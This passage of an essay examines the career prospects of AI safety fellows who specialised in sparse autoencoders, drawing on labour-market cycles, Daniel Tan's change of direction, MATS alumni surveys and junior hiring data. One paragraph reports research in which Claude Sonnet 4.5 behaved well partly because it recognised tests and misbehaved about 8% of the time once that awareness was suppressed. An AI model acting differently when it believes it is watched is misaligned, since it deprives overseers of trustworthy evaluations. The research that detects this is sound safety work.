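The model leaves out competition. Suppose there are only 30 jobs for the 60 fellows, and "success" means being good enough to get one. If outcomes are independent, about 30 fellows are good enough, give or take a few, and they fill 28 or 29 of the jobs on average. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, either 51 fellows are good enough and compete for the 30 jobs, or only 9 are good enough. Fellows then fill about 19 jobs on average, so each fellow's chance of getting one is 32%, compared with 47% when outcomes are independent.

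This assumes a fixed number of jobs. A successful method would probably create some, and if it created enough for all 51 fellows, each fellow's chance would return to 50%.

A method's decline can also hurt people who never used it. Suppose a neighbouring field normally has 20 candidates for 10 junior jobs. If 20 equally good former SAE researchers also apply, each candidate's chance falls from 50% to 25%.

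### The delay between choosing a field and finding a job

Newcomers choose a method well before they look for a permanent job, and demand can change in the meantime. The economist Richard Freeman studied this problem among engineers. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, gave an account of it that later labour economists have often used. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the cycle as follows:

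1. Demand for engineers suddenly rises, as it did when the United States established NASA in 1958. Training takes about four years, so the number of engineers can't grow immediately. Their wages jump, and employers complain of a shortage.
2. The high wages attract a large number of students to engineering.
3. Four years later, these students graduate at about the same time. Employers will hire them all only at a lower wage, and people start to talk about a glut.
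4. Fewer students choose engineering, which leads to another, usually smaller, shortage four years later.

If the supply and demand curves are straight lines, each swing in wages is in the opposite direction to the one before, and its size is a fixed multiple of the previous swing. With a multiple of 0.5, wages that start 20% above their long-run level are 10% below it after four years and 5% above it after eight. The multiple is larger when students react more strongly to wages, and the swings grow if it is greater than 1.

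*Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) describes a more recent case. Early in this century, American oil companies wanted many more petroleum engineers after decades of hiring very few, so they raised starting salaries. By 2015, there were five times as many graduates as in 2005–06. This was more than the industry was hiring, and a fall in oil prices reduced demand further.

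Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, had tried to limit the increase, but other departments admitted the students instead. The same could happen to a fellowship that cuts its interpretability places if other programmes take the people it turns away.

#### How long the delay is in alignment

A part-time newcomer who follows Nanda's advice needs seven or eight months to reach a first full project. Fellowships then add a wait. MATS, for example, closed applications for its June 2026 programme in January. The programme lasts three months and an extension adds six, so the whole route takes about 21 months. Someone who set out in autumn 2023, when the first SAE papers on language models appeared, would have been looking for a job in summer 2025, a few months after Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its SAE research.

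This is much less than an engineer's four years, but interest in a method can fade much faster than demand for a profession. Newcomers to alignment also have no signal as clear as a starting salary. They can see which methods appear in papers, but not how many jobs employers will offer to people who know them.

However, SAE researchers should find it easier to correct a mistake. The National Academy of Engineering points out that a labour market settles faster when students look ahead and people can adjust without lengthy training. An SAE researcher can learn another technique in weeks or months, without taking a second degree.

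### Daniel Tan's move away from SAEs

Daniel Tan, a newcomer who made this change, has described it in detail. Tan was a doctoral student and the first author of a paper on the reliability of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) recalls being very impressed by "sparse feature circuits", a way to trace how sparse autoencoder (SAE) features influence each other and the model's output. Tan expected such approaches to make language models fully understandable, and so "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon".

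Tan first worked at a hackathon on a tool for displaying these circuits. Then, in the training phase of Nanda's summer 2024 stream, Tan and a partner, Jacob Drori, tried to extend the circuits with transcoders. The results were mediocre, and Tan mainly concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. A search for the circuit that makes a small Gemma model refuse requests found little of interest.

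After six months, Tan decided to leave mechanistic interpretability, partly because of the disappointing results. Tan also cited a lack of good mentoring, poor self-management and "mediocre research taste", but thought the biggest problem was motivation. Tan wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and did not enjoy improving methods for their own sake.

Tan announced the move away from interpretability on 30 December 2024, about three months before Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with SAEs. Most people were becoming more optimistic about interpretability at the time, and Tan found it hard to leave just as the field seemed about to get interesting. Tan's own experiments had prompted the move before the method lost favour, so Tan was not following others out of the field.

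#### What Tan did next

Tan already had a place in the MATS stream of Owain Evans, who studies how language models think, mainly by testing their behaviour. The stream began in January 2025. The following month, having left one popular subject, Tan helped to start another with the first paper on emergent misalignment. *Daniel Tan*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists Tan as the second of the paper's eight authors and Evans as the last.

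Tan then had an extension at MATS, briefly led an independent research group, took a research job at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and most recently joined the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, according to Tan's *How I made my career choices* (2026). ML Anthology's *Tan, Daniel* lists two papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Tan was first author of one, which found that telling a model to misbehave during training can make it behave better afterwards.

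Tan kept some earlier interests after the change. In 2024, Tan most enjoyed finding weaknesses in other people's interpretability research. Tan's forum posts from June 2026 include *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, whose title suggests a similar criticism of a newer line of work.

Tan's search for suitable work took about a year and a half and was "a bit bumpy". Tan also found that the two programmes, Nanda's training phase and Evans's stream, burn out people like Tan quite easily, and now looks for jobs with a sustainable pace.

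Tan's case shows that a newcomer can leave a method quickly and do well, but not how often this happens. Tan had a doctoral position, a conference paper and a fellowship to go to. Someone with none of these might have left alignment after the same six months on SAEs. The SAE work may have helped Tan get into Evans's stream, or it may only have delayed the move.

### Three other SAE researchers

Public pages give some information about the three MATS alumni who helped create SAEBench. With Tan, they make a sample of four:

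| Person | Earlier experience | Work on SAEs | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Karvonen | Independent interpretability research | SAEBench, in Nanda's stream | MATS extension |
| Can Rager | Physics degree, ARENA, AI Safety Camp | Sparse feature circuits, SAEBench | Independent |
| David Chanin | Steering vector paper with Tan | Absorption, SAEBench, SynthSAEBench | Still studying SAEs in 2026 |
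| Daniel Tan | Steering vector paper with Chanin | Circuits with SAEs and transcoders | Arcadia Impact in 2026 |

The first two rows are out of date. The MATS pages *Adam Karvonen* and *Can Rager* both describe SAEBench as unfinished, so they show only what Karvonen and Rager were doing before the method lost favour.

Chanin and Tan are a more useful comparison. They wrote a paper together and both went on to work with SAEs. Tan later left SAE work while Chanin continued, and both were still doing alignment research in 2026. Chanin's example suggests that people can build a career on an unfashionable method, at least if they become one of its main developers, though there may not be room for many such specialists.

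This sample is heavily biased towards success, because helping to create a well-known benchmark is already an achievement, and people who leave a field have little reason to keep a research profile up to date. Suppose that of 20 SAE researchers, ten stay in alignment and ten leave, and a search finds 80% of those who stay but only 20% of those who leave. The search would find eight people who stayed and two who left, so 80% would seem to have stayed when the true figure is 50%.

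A better study would follow all 50 fellows named on MATS's list of papers from summer 2024. Sixteen worked on papers involving SAEs, and 34 did not. Even with complete records, if about 80% of fellows normally stay in the field, the two groups' retention rates could easily differ by up to roughly 24 percentage points by chance.

### What happens to fellows in general

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. MATS has also put the share of alumni working in AI safety or security at about 80%. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay analysed more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found a similar share, but warned that it might be unreliable. More than 10% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards, so staying in the field does not always mean having a permanent job.

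Such a figure can include people working independently, as an earlier survey shows. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of those it could have reached. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. The true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who did not reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The extremes are unlikely, but people with good news are probably more willing to answer.

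These alumni had attended MATS by summer 2023, before the SAE wave, so their careers are weak evidence of its effects. The winter 2023-24 cohort, which did the most interpretability work, is more relevant. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who had continued into a four-month extension, and 18 responded about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work and three had no job.

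Many fellows had hoped to join one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and went on to do safety work there. One fellow got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety. Another co-founded Decode Research, which builds SAE tools, so interest in SAEs also created some work.

The responses date from December 2024, when SAEs were still popular, so the method's decline cannot explain why three fellows were unemployed. MATS thought the common problems were a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme to industry, and limited skills or experience. It also noted that more people wanted safety jobs than there were openings.

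#### What alumni thought had helped them

If a fellowship mainly teaches one method, its value should fall when employers lose interest in the method. If it mainly provides general skills and contacts, more of the value should remain. The unsigned analysis of MATS selection data includes a survey of 123 alumni from the third quarter of 2025 that bears on this. Its conclusions rank connections and credentials above skills, but the numbers are less clear:

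| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |

Skills were mentioned most often. Connections and credentials lead only if the last three rows are added together, which gives 75 mentions but may count the same person three times. The 2024 survey had a similar result. When MATS asked how the programme had helped alumni in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers recognise.

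A mentor's reference should keep most of its value when a method goes out of fashion, because it describes how someone works. The lasting value of skills is harder to judge, since "research or technical skills" could mean anything from designing a fair experiment to training a sparse autoencoder.

### How well the skills transfer

The best evidence that interpretability researchers can change direction comes from Nanda's team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It now starts with a practical safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, even if the work no longer counts as interpretability. The team had found that its skills, tools and tastes "transfer well" to problems outside its old field.

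One of its examples is an Anthropic project on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, but this was partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This made the model less aware that it was being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

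The skills a newcomer learned in a first SAE project remained useful even though SAEs were no longer the best choice. In that project, the newcomer would have added or removed an SAE feature's direction and checked how the model's behaviour changed. The Anthropic researchers did much the same, but took the direction from two prompts instead of from an SAE's dictionary. SAEs did not beat this simpler approach, and the newcomer would already know most of its steps.

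Other skills are more general. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says interpretability researchers have a lot of experience with the ways an investigation of a model can mislead them. If a model leaves a security flaw in important code, for instance, someone has to work out whether it was confused or acting deliberately. Interpretability researchers also know how to look for explanations that nobody has suggested yet, and SAEs are still a good tool for this.

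Knowledge of SAE design probably transfers less well. Nanda does not think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was mostly trying to improve SAEs' scores on mediocre measures. A fellow who spent those months adjusting a sparsity penalty may have learned less of use elsewhere than one who compared SAEs with linear probes on many datasets, because the second fellow would know how to test any new method fairly.

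#### Why changing direction is harder for a fellow

The DeepMind researchers kept their salaries, colleagues and computers while they looked for better problems. Fellows may have to change direction between grants, without a mentor, while applying for jobs. The team also has some motive to believe its skills are still valuable. Nanda himself thinks people exaggerate how easily a researcher can switch areas.

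The disadvantage also depends on how far a fellow moves, since MATS gives applicants less credit for experience in more distant areas when it scores them. Moving from SAEs to another part of interpretability, or perhaps to studying models' written reasoning, should therefore weaken an application fairly little, while moving to security or governance could weaken it much more.

Another risk is that former SAE researchers all move to the same new work. Google DeepMind encouraged other interpretability researchers to take up its new approach. If many former SAE researchers choose the same few practical problems from the team's list, they will again compete with each other, and their careers will again depend on the success of the same line of research. The list is broad enough to make this less likely than it was with SAEs.

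### Competition for junior jobs

Researchers who left SAEs in 2025 had to find something new while the number of newcomers was growing quickly. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the programme received 1,454 complete applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. It also had more places, but applications per fellow still rose from about 15 to 18. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that some leave places unfilled.

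People who finish a fellowship still have to compete for jobs. In interviews from late 2025, MATS Research found that organisations could not hire all the promising junior researchers because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Even with enough money, an organisation can add only a few juniors per supervisor before the quality of supervision drops. Many therefore hired only people who could work with little guidance, and some thought a three-month fellowship project was too short to show who could.

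The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague they knew, more than publications. This should help a fellow whose SAE project led nowhere but who impressed their mentor. It is less helpful to someone who worked mostly alone and was counting on a paper about a popular method.

Job advertisements also suggest that junior researchers have few openings. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority, so some of those roles may also have been open to juniors. The count includes jobs outside research, such as chief of staff, and leaves out unadvertised jobs.

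A larger collection, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), gives a rough idea of the number of research jobs. It covers AI safety advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Research was among the main skills for 1,571 of them, or about 520 a year. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish a fellowship in 2026, as expected, there would be four or five fellows for every research job advertised in an average year.

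The real ratio could be much better or worse. Some advertisements are for several positions, many jobs never appear on the board, and some fellows return to a doctorate or an existing job. But many of the advertised jobs require experience that recent fellows lack, and people from outside the fellowships apply too. The same analysis found more demand for information security than for research at AI companies, and concluded that the field's training programmes probably concentrate too much on research.

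None of these figures separates former SAE researchers from everyone else. The shortage of junior jobs would have affected them whatever they had worked on, and it began before SAEs lost favour, since some fellows were already unemployed in December 2024. But the shortage does make it harder to change direction. Someone who needs three months to learn a new subject is competing with people who have already published on it, for jobs where the employer has little time to train anyone.
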